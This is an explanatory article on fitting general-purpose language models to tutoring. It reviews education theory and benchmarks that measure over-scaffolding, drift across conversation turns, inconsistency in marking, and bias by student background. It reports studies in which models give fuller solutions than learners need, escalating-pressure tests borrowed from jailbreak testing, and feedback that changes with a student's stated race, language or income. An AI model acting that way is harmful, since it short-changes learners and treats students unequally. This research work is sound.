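# Adapting general-purpose language models for teaching, and the risk of uneven instruction without it

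## What does it mean to adapt a language model for teaching?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT are general-purpose. Developers train them to help with any task, from writing code to planning a holiday, and give them no special training for education. Students still use them for schoolwork, and companies and universities build tutoring products on them. Adapting such a model for teaching means changing its instructions, the material it works from or its training, so that its replies help people learn as well as get things done.

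### From text prediction to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Each error leads to a slight adjustment of the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including a worked solution or a classroom dialogue, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to do so through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. At this stage the examples are mostly conversations in which someone makes a request and an assistant fulfils it.

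The next stage is preference training, in which people, or sometimes other models, compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers can use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

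Much therefore depends on what the people comparing replies count as better. Developers commonly aim for an assistant that is honest, harmless and helpful, and for most requests, such as a translation, the helpful reply is the complete one. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, point out that a helpful reply in education instead leads the student through the problem in steps and holds back the immediate answer. They coined "pedagogical alignment" for the aim of making a model follow good teaching practice in this way, and found that the open models they tested tended to give direct solutions before any such training. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, argue that training that rewards helpfulness favours always helping, while a tutor has to give the right amount of help at the right moment.

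### Two correct replies

A student working on the equation 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" The example comes from *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the ways AI tutors can damage learning. A tutor could reply that x is 5 and show the steps, subtracting 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15 and then dividing by 3. Or it could ask the student to put 2 in place of x and see what comes out.

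Neither reply contains an error, but the second leaves the student with something to do. Three times 2 plus 5 is 11, so the student learns that the guess fails and that the result is 9 too low. A student who notices that each extra unit of x adds 3 can then reach x = 5 unaided. One who doesn't notice can still test further guesses without needing anyone to confirm them.

Hazra and colleagues call the full derivation "correct, clear, and pedagogically harmful". They argue that it removes the mental work through which understanding forms, and that its fluency encourages students to accept answers without checking them. "Harmful" is a strong word for a single reply, because a student who has solved twenty such equations and made a slip loses little by seeing the solution, and a beginner who has never seen one solved may need to see it in full. The argument is stronger for a tutor that replies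 this way every time.

The two replies differ in instructional value, which is how much a response helps a learner understand and later work unaided. An accuracy test cannot detect this difference because both replies would get full marks.

### Ideas from education research

Most of the vocabulary for deciding which reply suits which student predates language models by decades. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a text from the 1930s in a recent translation, Vygotsky (2017) describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for children two years older, while the other gets only six months ahead. Vygotsky's zone of proximal development (the translation has "proximate") is the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. Teaching aimed below the zone repeats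 what the learner can already do, and teaching aimed beyond it has nothing to build on. The zone is hard for a tutor to find because the two children look identical on unaided work, and either could ask "Is x = 2?" The difference appears only when somebody offers help and watches what happens.

The usual name for temporary support that makes a task manageable in this way is scaffolding. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, traces the term to a 1976 paper by Wood, Bruner and Ross on how tutors help children with problems they can't solve alone. A review of later research, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), identifies three characteristics: support is contingent, or responsive to what the learner is currently doing; it fades as the learner improves; and responsibility for the work passes to the learner. With the equation, a tutor might first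 ask what to subtract from both sides, give no such hint on the next problem, and by the fifth expect the student to check the answer without a reminder.

Zhang and colleagues add two terms, over-scaffolding and pushing for rigour. Over-scaffolding means giving support that lowers the demands of a task more than the situation requires, so that the tutor does thinking the student could have done. Pushing for rigour means raising the demands on a student who is ready, for instance by asking the student to explain a correct answer or by setting a harder variant of the task.

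The worry about over-scaffolding is based on the idea of productive struggle. The standard account of this idea comes from a 2007 review of mathematics teaching by Hiebert and Grouws, which the blog post *Something fun for a change* quotes at length. They define struggle as effort to make sense of something that is not immediately apparent, on problems within the student's reach. They explicitly exclude needless frustration and the despair of a student to whom little of the material makes sense, so the concept does not justify simply refusing to help.

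Human teachers find this hard too. *Productive struggle in middle school mathematics classrooms* (Warshauer, 2014) analyses 186 episodes in which students of six Texas teachers got stuck on problems about proportion. Drawing on earlier classroom research, Warshauer describes how teachers who want to help can remove the difficulty from a task by telling the answer, reducing the problem to a mechanical procedure, or asking questions so narrow that the student reaches the answer without seeing the connections. The last of these matters for language models, because a tutor that never states the solution can still ask questions that leave the student little to work out. The study is exploratory and describes patterns of struggle and response, but it does not measure how much each response improved learning.

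The general problem, known as the assistance dilemma, is when to give students help and when to withhold it. *Assistance dilemma*, from LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, explains that too little help leaves students floundering and wasting time, while too much can reduce their engagement or keep lasting memories from forming. LearnLab does not expect the long debate over direct instruction and discovery to be settled entirely in favour of either. The right amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows, and researchers have to find it case by case.

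Teachers need to know what to say as well as when to help. In *Those Who Understand*, Shulman (1986) compared American tests for teachers from two periods. A California examination of 1875 gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching and nearly all the rest to subject matter, while state evaluations in the 1980s assessed teaching procedures and hardly covered the subject. Shulman argued that both missed a kind of knowledge particular to teachers, which he called pedagogical content knowledge. It consists of the examples, analogies and explanations that make a topic comprehensible, and an understanding of what makes the topic hard and which misconceptions students bring to it. In his view, a proper examination would include questions about the most likely misunderstandings of photosynthesis among preadolescents, and so could distinguish a biology teacher from a biology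 major.

The equation shows why such knowledge is useful. Some beginners read 3x as two digits side by side, so if they are told to check x = 2 by substituting it, they get 32 + 5 = 37 and are baffled. A tutor who knows this misconception will ask them what 3x means. Someone can be good at solving equations without knowing about the misconception, so a model's high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence that it can teach mathematics. Shulman also describes curricular knowledge, which means knowing the available materials and what students have met in earlier years and in their other classes. A general-purpose model answering a stranger's question lacks most of this knowledge unless somebody supplies it.

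### Steady value and steady action

Adaptation might improve contextual fit and consistency. Contextual fit is how well a response suits the particular learner, level, curriculum, language and moment. Consistency means that instructional value stays steady across repeated runs, wordings, turns of a conversation, learners and subjects. Repeated runs can differ because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a hint one time and a full solution the next.

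An average score doesn't show this kind of variation. Suppose a teacher rates replies from 0 to 10 for instructional value, and a reply rated below 5 leaves the student no better off. Tutor A's replies to six students earn 7, 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7, while Tutor B's earn 10, 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4. Both average 7, but half of Tutor B's students are no better off. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, is about 0.6 for Tutor A and 3 for Tutor B. It also matters which students get the low-rated replies. If these are spread at random, each student will still get some good replies over a term, but if they all go to students who write in a second language, those students will be at a lasting disadvantage that the average doesn't show.

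A tutor can be consistent without always doing the same thing, as the invented scores below show. Tutor C breaks the problem into steps every time, while Tutor D changes its approach to suit the situation.

| Moment | Tutor C | Tutor D |
|---|---|---|
| The student cannot start | Breaks the problem into steps: 8 | Breaks the problem into steps: 8 |
| The student has made a slip and could find it | Breaks the problem into steps: 5 | Asks the student to substitute and check: 8 |
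| The student has solved the problem and could go further | Breaks the problem into steps: 2 | Asks why the method works: 7 |

Tutor C acts the same way every time but varies widely in value, whereas Tutor D never repeats a move and hardly varies in value. Real tutoring sessions call for different moves at different moments. In the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues gave to experienced mathematics teachers, the teachers marked 738 moments as right for scaffolding and 260 as right for pushing for rigour. A tutor that scaffolded at every one of these moments would suit the first group but not the second, yet it would get top marks on a test that only counted scaffolding moves.

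### Routes of adaptation and ways of measuring them

Developers and teachers have four main ways of fitting a general-purpose model to teaching:

- They can write a system instruction, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins and that tells it how to behave, for example to ask for the student's attempt first.
- They can ground the model in a curriculum, textbook or course, so that its explanations follow the material the student is actually studying.
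- They can fine-tune it on examples of good teaching, or on pairs of replies in which one teaches better than the other.
- They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tutoring, often with another language model playing the student, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

The first two leave the model itself unchanged, which makes them cheap and easy to reverse. The other two alter it.

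Testing whether an adaptation works requires rating many replies, and expert teachers are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' responses, usually against a written rubric. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, the tutor model takes over a real tutoring session at a moment chosen by teachers and exchanges a few turns with a simulated student. A language model then describes what the tutor did, and a classifier, also a language model, uses the description to label the tutor's behaviour as scaffolding, pushing for rigour or over-scaffolding. The judge stands in for a teacher's opinion, so its scores deserve trust only as far as they agree with teachers' ratings. Even a perfect judge of this kind would rate only the teaching, and its scores would not show whether a student could solve the next equation alone.

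Researchers test students and commonly report the outcome as an effect size in standard deviations. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If students with a tutor average 66 on a test, students without one average 63, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student does better than about 58 per cent of the untutored group. Effect sizes let researchers compare results from tests with different scales, but they depend on how varied the students are. In a more uniform class, with a standard deviation of 6, the same three-point difference would give an effect size of 0.5.

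Very large effect sizes from small groups are suspect, and there is an example in the research on scaffolding. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues compared four ways of teaching young children a construction task, with eight children in each group. In one of them, contingent instruction, the tutor took more control after a child failed and less after a child succeeded. Hendrick reports that the advantage of this method was between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. Even the lower figure would put the average child in that group ahead of more than 99.9 per cent of the children taught another way. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered replication with 285 three-year-olds, which found no benefit from contingent instruction when the children later worked alone. The tutors followed the prescribed method about as faithfully as the original ones, 68.9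 per cent of the time against 70, so careless tutoring is unlikely to explain the different result.

Three-year-olds with wooden blocks are very different from teenagers with equations, and Smit told Hendrick that the result is no reason to abandon scaffolding. It does count against simply telling a model to give "more help after failure, less after success," even though that rule would fit into one line of a system instruction and any model could follow it consistently. Wood himself came to doubt that anyone can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

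## How evenly does an unadapted model teach?

If nobody can say in advance how long a learner should struggle, a tutor has to judge it moment by moment. A general-purpose model makes that judgement in every reply, and it may judge well for one student or subject and badly for the next. Researchers have measured several kinds of unevenness, but mostly one at a time, on different models and on scales that can't be converted into one another. Most of the models were also given at least a line telling them to act as a tutor or marker, so few were completely unadapted.

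### Between teaching moments

The most direct evidence comes from TutorMoments, a test by Zhang and colleagues. It uses transcripts of one-to-one online lessons, nearly all in mathematics, with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers picked out moments in the transcripts and described them in their own words. The researchers kept all 260 moments that a majority thought were right for pushing for rigour, and drew another 260 at random from the larger group that called for scaffolding.

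At each of these 520 moments, the model that takes over is given the whole lesson so far and writes three replies, with two from a simulated student in between. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student and can read what the real child went on to say, which helps it keep showing the child's misconceptions. Seven models went through all the moments twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an explicit one. The plain prompt told them only to use everything they knew about great tutoring. The explicit prompt described scaffolding, over-scaffolding and pushing for rigour, and told them to scaffold when the content was hard for the student and to push once the student had mastered the basics.

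Each model gets three scores:

- Appropriate scaffolding is the share of the 260 scaffolding moments at which the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding.
- Appropriate rigour is the share of the 260 rigour moments at which the tutor pushed for rigour without over-scaffolding.
- Avoiding over-scaffolding is the share of all 520 moments at which the tutor did not over-scaffold.

The table gives the results in per cent, with the original human tutors for comparison.

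| Tutor | Scaffolding, plain | Rigour, plain | Avoids over-scaffolding, plain | Scaffolding, explicit | Rigour, explicit | Avoids over-scaffolding, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 | 20.8 | 46.2 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 43.7 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 | 8.8 | 37.9 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 22.3 | 54.6 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
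| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 88.5 | 64.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 77.3 | 53.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 59.8 |
| Human tutors | 45.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 | – | – | – |

With the plain prompt, every model did far better at moments that called for support than at moments that called for challenge. GPT-5.5 pushed for rigour appropriately at 4.6 per cent of the rigour moments (12 of 260), compared with 53.1 per cent (138) with the explicit prompt. A push earns no credit if the tutor also over-scaffolds in the same replay, and GPT-5.5 over-scaffolded at 83 per cent of all moments. Much of the failure was therefore too much help. The low figure does not mean that GPT-5.5 almost never asked students to explain anything, and some of the replays that earned no credit may have included good questions.

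The scores have a loophole, because a tutor may scaffold and push for rigour within the same three replies. One that breaks every problem into steps and then always asks "why?" could do well in both columns without telling the two kinds of moment apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore also sorted the tutors' actions into 13 categories, such as hints and requests for justification, and measured how much the mix changes between scaffolding and rigour moments. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

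D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i))

Here P(i) is the share of actions in category i at one kind of moment, and Q(i) is the share at the other. Suppose a tutor uses only hints and requests for justification, split 80 to 20 at scaffolding moments and 50 to 50 at rigour moments. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the split were the same at both, the divergence would be zero. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so the researchers computed the divergence in both directions.

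Human tutors had a divergence of about 0.18 either way. GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt had about 0.05, so it behaved almost identically whether a child was stuck or ready for more. The explicit prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 0.14 to over 0.3. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed near 0.18, while its rigour score rose from 20.8 to 83.1 per cent. Opus seems to have improved mainly by changing how it taught in every situation, and much less by getting better at telling situations apart.

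Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The explicit prompt names the qualities that the scoring rewards, so results with that prompt partly measure whether a model can follow a description of the marking scheme. Also, when more than one teacher judged a moment, they all agreed about scaffolding 68 per cent of the time and about rigour 63 per cent of the time, so no tutor could satisfy every teacher in the remaining cases.

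The automatic scoring is especially weak on rigour. On held-out lessons, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge found 55 per cent of the pushes for rigour that teachers had described, and 76 per cent of the pushes it reported matched the teachers' accounts. At those rates it reports about 73 pushes for every 100 that teachers see, so the true rigour rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows. An error of that size cannot explain a rise from 12 moments to 138, unless the judge was far worse at spotting pushes under one prompt than under the other.

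The comparison with human tutors needs the most care. Zhang and colleagues had told the teachers to flag ineffective tutoring, so the moments over-represent these tutors' mistakes. The humans score about as well as plainly prompted models, but this is not evidence that models match ordinary tutors. A fair comparison would need moments that were not chosen for the tutors' mistakes.

### What models do that expert tutors don't

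The moves are a better basis for comparison than the scores. With the plain prompt, explanation made up 13 to 34 per cent of the models' moves, depending on the model, against 18 per cent of the human tutors'. Questions that lead the student step by step towards an answer made up 16 to 23 per cent, against 10 per cent for the human tutors. Under the explicit prompt, explanation became rarer, and most models asked for justification 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. At rigour moments they adapted almost entirely by asking for justification, although a tutor can also set a harder problem or step back and let the student work.

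*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared seven models with expert and novice tutors, using 296 dialogues in which a student has made a mathematical error. An expert tutor and all seven models had replied to each dialogue, and a novice tutor had replied to 76 of them. Human annotators had rated every reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Experts scored clearly above novices. The larger models came close to the experts on average, while Phi-3, a small model, did about as badly as the novices. All seven models, including GPT-4, are now old.

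The models and experts got similar ratings but taught differently. The models pressed students less for accuracy and reasoning, and their replies were longer, more polite and harder to read. Across all tutors, replies tended to be rated higher when the tutor pressed for accuracy or reasoning, and slightly lower when they were more polite. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used automatic classifiers to detect when tutors pressed for accuracy or reasoning, and the one for accuracy was poor. It scored 0.61 on a hand-checked sample, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

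Models can approach experts here yet over-scaffold heavily in TutorMoments because the two ratings reward different things. In the dialogue data, a single reply gets credit for containing guidance and a clear next step, and none of the four criteria penalises a tutor for giving more guidance than the student needed. A model that explains everything at length can therefore score well on that scale while taking over the student's thinking.

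### Over the turns of a conversation

A model that tutors well at first may get worse as the conversation continues. Hazra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the SAFETUTORS benchmark. It has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three language models vote on whether the tutor's output shows a harm from one of 11 categories.

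Averaged over all 11 categories of harm, the rate was about 6 percentage points higher in conversations than in single exchanges for physics and chemistry, and 11 points higher for mathematics. The best-known result, a rise in pedagogical failures from 17.7 to 77.8 per cent, covers only the category that Hazra and colleagues call pedagogical relationship risk: excessive trust in the AI's authority, dependence on the AI and emotional attachment to it. Most of the other categories had little room to rise. Cognitive harm in mathematics, which includes doing the student's thinking, rose from 72.6 to 87.3 per cent. Harm from false or misleading content fell from 60.5 to 11.9 per cent.

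The conversations differ from the single questions in more than length, so the larger jump does not show that length alone makes models worse. The researchers wrote both sets to invite failure. In a single exchange, the simulated student adds a tempting request, such as asking for a shortcut, to an ordinary problem. In a conversation, the student begins innocently and presses harder with each message, a pattern borrowed from tests of whether models can be persuaded to break their safety rules. Length and pressure therefore rise together. Separating their effects would take equally long conversations with a cooperative student, or the same pressing message at the first turn and at the sixth, and SAFETUTORS has neither comparison.

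The way failures are counted may also contribute to the observed rise. The published percentages are consistent with one verdict per conversation, not one per reply, and a longer conversation gives the tutor more chances to fail. If one bad reply is enough to fail the whole conversation, a tutor with a constant 17.7 per cent failure rate at each turn would fail at least once in 62 per cent of five-turn conversations and 79 per cent of eight-turn ones. That is close to the observed rise, without the tutor getting any worse. But the same calculation would put cognitive harm at almost 100 per cent, which is higher than the observed rate, so repeated chances are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

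Models' results in single exchanges predicted their results in conversations poorly. On single questions, GPT-5-mini appeared much safer than the other models in several categories. In physics, its rate of motivational harm, such as encouraging shortcuts or dulling curiosity, was 33 per cent, while most of the others were above 60. In physics conversations, its rate was 98 per cent, the highest of all 11 models. Larger models were not reliably safer either. In single exchanges, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, was less harmful than the 7-billion version on 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and category, and more harmful on 14.

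### Between subjects

The same model can also fail in different ways in different subjects. Among the open-weight models in the SAFETUTORS conversations, epistemic harm, such as presenting claims on authority alone or hiding where they come from, affected about 26 per cent of conversations in mathematics but roughly 80 per cent in physics and chemistry. In single exchanges, the models poorly matched the learner's level or background in about 27 per cent of cases in mathematics, against 72 per cent in physics. Harm to students' ability to check and regulate their own work was very common in all three subjects and most common in mathematics, at 93 per cent of conversations.

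Mathematics may lend itself to some kinds of good teaching, since a student can check a sum without trusting anybody. But some of the difference between subjects could also come from the question sets. The mathematics problems came from a collection of tutoring dialogues and the others from a separate science dataset, and a model then rewrote them all to provoke particular harms. The pattern would be more convincing if it also appeared with independently chosen questions.

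There is much less evidence outside mathematics and science. In the humanities, researchers have mostly studied essay feedback and marking, where they have looked at other kinds of variation.

### Between repeated runs

Researchers have measured variation between runs mostly in marking, because two marks for the same piece of work are easier to compare than two explanations. They usually report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between pieces of work. A value of 1 means repeated markings agree perfectly.

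By that measure current models can be very steady. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 165 psychology assignments from three British universities five times each. The correlations were between 0.968 and 0.999. Even so, the least steady model changed the degree class of 22 assignments at least once, while the steadiest changed only one. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for 15 handwritten exams that Anthropic's Claude Code marked twice, a week apart. No exam changed grade, but 15 is a very small sample.

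Corsi and colleagues had set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. Some newer models can't be set to zero. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each marked 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 65.2 per cent of the students the same mark every time. GPT-5, whose minimum temperature was 1, did so for 13 per cent. A single student's marks varied by at most 1 point with GPT-4.1 and 5 points with GPT-5. Temperature is a plausible cause of the difference, but the models differ in other ways too.

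The latest models still show this variation. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on a 26-item rubric adapted from a university course. When the same model marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Language models wrote the projects, so marks for students' work might vary more or less.

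A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical marks either. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed its marks on short physics questions, but gave the same mark out of 20 in every run to only about 10 per cent of essays. Its rankings of the essays were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 between runs, but their correlation with the human ranking was about 0.1, barely better than a random order.

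A model can therefore be consistent but wrong. Corsi and colleagues found that all three of their models consistently pulled marks towards the middle. Two assignments that human markers placed 10 points apart ended up only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. Work that deserved less than 50 got about 12 points too many, and first-class work got about 12 too few. Running the model again and averaging the marks would not help, since the error hardly changes from run to run.

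Steadiness under one set of instructions is also weak evidence that a model will stay steady when someone rewords them. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the marking prompt, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about typical marks and the order of judgement. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across these versions, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. No version was best for all three models, and the full university rubric made Gemini less accurate.

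Live teaching probably varies more than any of this suggests, because a tutor's questions change what the student says next. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner questioned students about their own programs. When the grading model marked 50 fixed transcripts five times, the intraclass correlation was 0.978. When the same students sat two separate examinations with new questions, their two scores had an ordinary correlation of only 0.31. The model isn't responsible for all of the gap, since students have good and bad days and some questions suit them better than others. But marking the same transcript repeatedly doesn't measure how much the questions and answers vary between examinations.

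### Between learners

Researchers have tested whether the quality of teaching depends on who the student is by giving models identical work and changing only the description of the student.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested this in *Marked Pedagogies* with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They asked four models, of which GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the strongest, for comments that would best address the student's needs, and added one sentence describing the student. When that sentence said the student was an English language learner, the comments focused more on spelling, verb tenses and apostrophes and less on evidence and counterarguments. For the same essay, the models invited a student described as exceeding academic standards to "consider" and "strengthen", but corrected one described as not meeting them. Students described as Black received more praise and more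 comments about personal experience than those described as white, and less criticism of unclear sentences and unsupported claims.

The models had the essay itself in every case, so the label describing the student added nothing about how well it was written. Some of the differences might still pass for sensible adaptation, since a teacher may well pay more attention to the English of someone who is still learning it, but a student's race is no reason to withhold criticism of an argument. The prompt did invite the models to use the description, since it asked about the student's needs and gave no other information about the student. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers supplied only a name that suggested race or gender.

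The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each group and measured how much more often those words appeared. For English learners, the words' share was 78 per cent higher than in feedback with no description. The researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them, so the method itself produces part of that increase.

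Models also explain things differently to different students. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, fictional profiles of Indian and American students and asked for explanations of mathematics and science problems. They measured the difficulty of the language with standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade needed to follow a text. In every model, explanations were simpler for lower-income students in both countries and for Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language instead of English. Disability had the same effect in most models. The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised combinations of traits reached 2.55 grade levels.

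That is a large difference in wording, but readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, not the quality of an explanation, and many students at expensive universities would learn more from shorter words and sentences. Gupta and colleagues' second result is harder to excuse. They had the models choose among worked problems at five levels of difficulty, and the choices varied with students' social background in a similar way. A student who gets easier problems because their family income is low loses the chance to show that they could do harder ones.

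Unlike the previous two studies, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) followed tutoring conversations. It tested five model tutors, one of which was specially trained for teaching. The researchers told every tutor to guide the student with questions and hints without revealing the answer, so even the other four were not quite unadapted. The simulated student stayed the same throughout, while the description of the student given to the tutor varied by gender, immigration background, first language or family income. A model judge then scored the tutor's turns on five aspects of teaching, such as whether the tutor broke the problem down and whether it gave away the answer.

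Descriptions of first language and immigration background produced the largest differences, mainly in physics. In mathematics, the gaps were largest in how far the tutor broke the work into steps and offered a usable next step, while in physics and chemistry the tone of its corrections was among the aspects that varied most. More capable models were not fairer. GPT-5-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had some of the widest gaps, while the small Llama 3.1 8B had hardly any until the researchers replaced the explicit description with a name.

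Zhao and colleagues express each gap as a rank-biserial correlation, which compares the scores for two descriptions question by question. It is zero if neither group does better overall and 1 or −1 if one group always does better. They treat 0.10 as the smallest difference that matters in practice. The largest gap was 0.28, for first language with DeepSeek-R1 in physics. They average the sizes of the gaps without their direction, so the averages don't show which group was taught better. Averaging sizes also means that chance can only raise the result. With 150 questions, the number used for GPT-5-mini in physics, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.075, or about 0.15 if the two scores differed on only 30 of them. Some of the gaps just above 0.10 could therefore be run-to-run variation. Running every conversation twice with the same description would show how many.

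## Why does general training produce uneven teaching judgement?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this unevenness, most of which concern how developers train general-purpose models. Few studies test these explanations against each other, so much of the evidence is indirect and some of it fits more than one explanation.

### Training that rewards direct help

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why models tend to answer when they should teach. First, pre-training text is full of questions followed directly by answers. Second, preference training usually scores one reply at a time, so an immediate solution scores higher than a question that would help the student three turns later.

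The habit of giving answers is more likely to come from preference training than from pre-training, though pre-training may supply the answers themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that a model fresh from pre-training may follow a quiz question with another one, because quiz questions often come in lists.

If so, the reward models that guide preference training should often misjudge tutoring replies. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) tested this on 414 pairs of replies to students' mistakes, after people had marked the better reply in each. A strong general-purpose reward model picked the same reply in 64 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model a sixteenth of its size, trained on comparisons of tutoring replies, did so in 74 per cent.

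The small model's true advantage is probably less than ten points. Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures of training data, and with the plainer ones the small model reached only 68 or 69 per cent. The people marking the pairs had degrees in computer science or language processing and were not necessarily teachers. The study establishes a mismatch between two ideas of a good reply, but it does not identify what the mismatch is or show that the general model went wrong by preferring direct answers.

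Macina and colleagues trained general-purpose models to tutor a simulated student. In one version of the experiment, they rewarded the tutor only for the student's improvement on a new variant of the problem. The student could not see the tutor's words while attempting the variant, so the tutor gained nothing by giving away the solution. It still did so in 61 per cent of conversations. The tutor therefore most likely brought the habit from its earlier training and kept it because the reward did not penalise it.

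Models differ widely in how well they can hint without solving the problem. In *CSTutorBench*, Lane and Kageler (2026) tested 11 models as tutors for middle-school students who program a virtual robot by dragging blocks together. All the models had instructions not to give away answers. On the eight questions that tested hinting, OpenAI's gpt-oss earned 1 of 16 possible points, while two Google models and one from Nvidia each earned 13. Lane and Kageler suspect that preference training gave gpt-oss a "helpfulness compulsion", but they did not test this. The other models had also been through assistant training, so that training does not inevitably produce such a compulsion.

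The jump in TutorMoments scores with the explicit prompt suggests that most models can hold back help but don't unless asked. A constant habit of helping is enough to make teaching uneven, because the same full explanation that helps a lost beginner also does the work of a student who could have managed alone. But this habit can't explain why comments on an essay change with the student's stated race.

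### Subject knowledge without teaching knowledge

A model may also be good at a subject but poor at identifying what makes it hard for beginners, the gap Shulman described in teachers. If this gap matters for models, those that are better at solving problems will not reliably be better tutors, and extra training in the subject might even make a model a worse tutor.

CSTutorBench seems to show this. Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba specialised for writing code, scored 52 per cent overall, against 79 and 78 per cent for two general-purpose models from the same family. The benchmark has 17 questions, each marked from 0 to 2 on eight criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed the marks and a person reviewed them. The table shows where the specialised model lost points, as a percentage of the marks available.

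| Criterion | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the reply short | 0 | 53 | 24 |
| Writes plain conversation, without code or layout marks | 18 | 85 | 100 |
| Makes no false claims about the blocks, sensors or robot | 53 | 85 | 82 |
| Leaves the student knowing what to try next | 53 | 68 | 82 |
| Hints without giving the solution (8 questions) | 44 | 69 | 69 |
| Builds on the student's earlier attempts (6 questions) | 33 | 67 | 50 |
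| All criteria | 52 | 79 | 78 |

Length and formatting account for slightly more than half of the gap with either sibling. These are faults of style, but they matter to a twelve-year-old, who may not read a long reply full of code. Developers of a coding tool have little reason to remove them.

The accuracy row is a bigger problem for the usual interpretation, that the code specialist had expertise it failed to teach. The specialist made more false claims about the robot than the other models in its family did, so it was weaker on the subject itself. The students' programs are stored in a format that hardly appears in ordinary code collections, and a model trained to write professional software may have had little preparation for it. The two general models also belong to later generations of the family, and each model answered each question only once with the prompt used for these scores.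 The comparison is therefore weak evidence about why the specialist failed as a tutor, though it is still a good reason not to choose a tutor by its coding ability.

Other benchmarks separate the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. *MathTutorBench* (2025) reports that skill at solving problems does not directly make a model good at teaching, and that the two seem to trade off as models become more specialised in tutoring. This trade-off does not always occur, however. When Macina and colleagues trained models of four sizes as tutors, all four improved in teaching on that benchmark and kept their accuracy in diagnosing mistakes.

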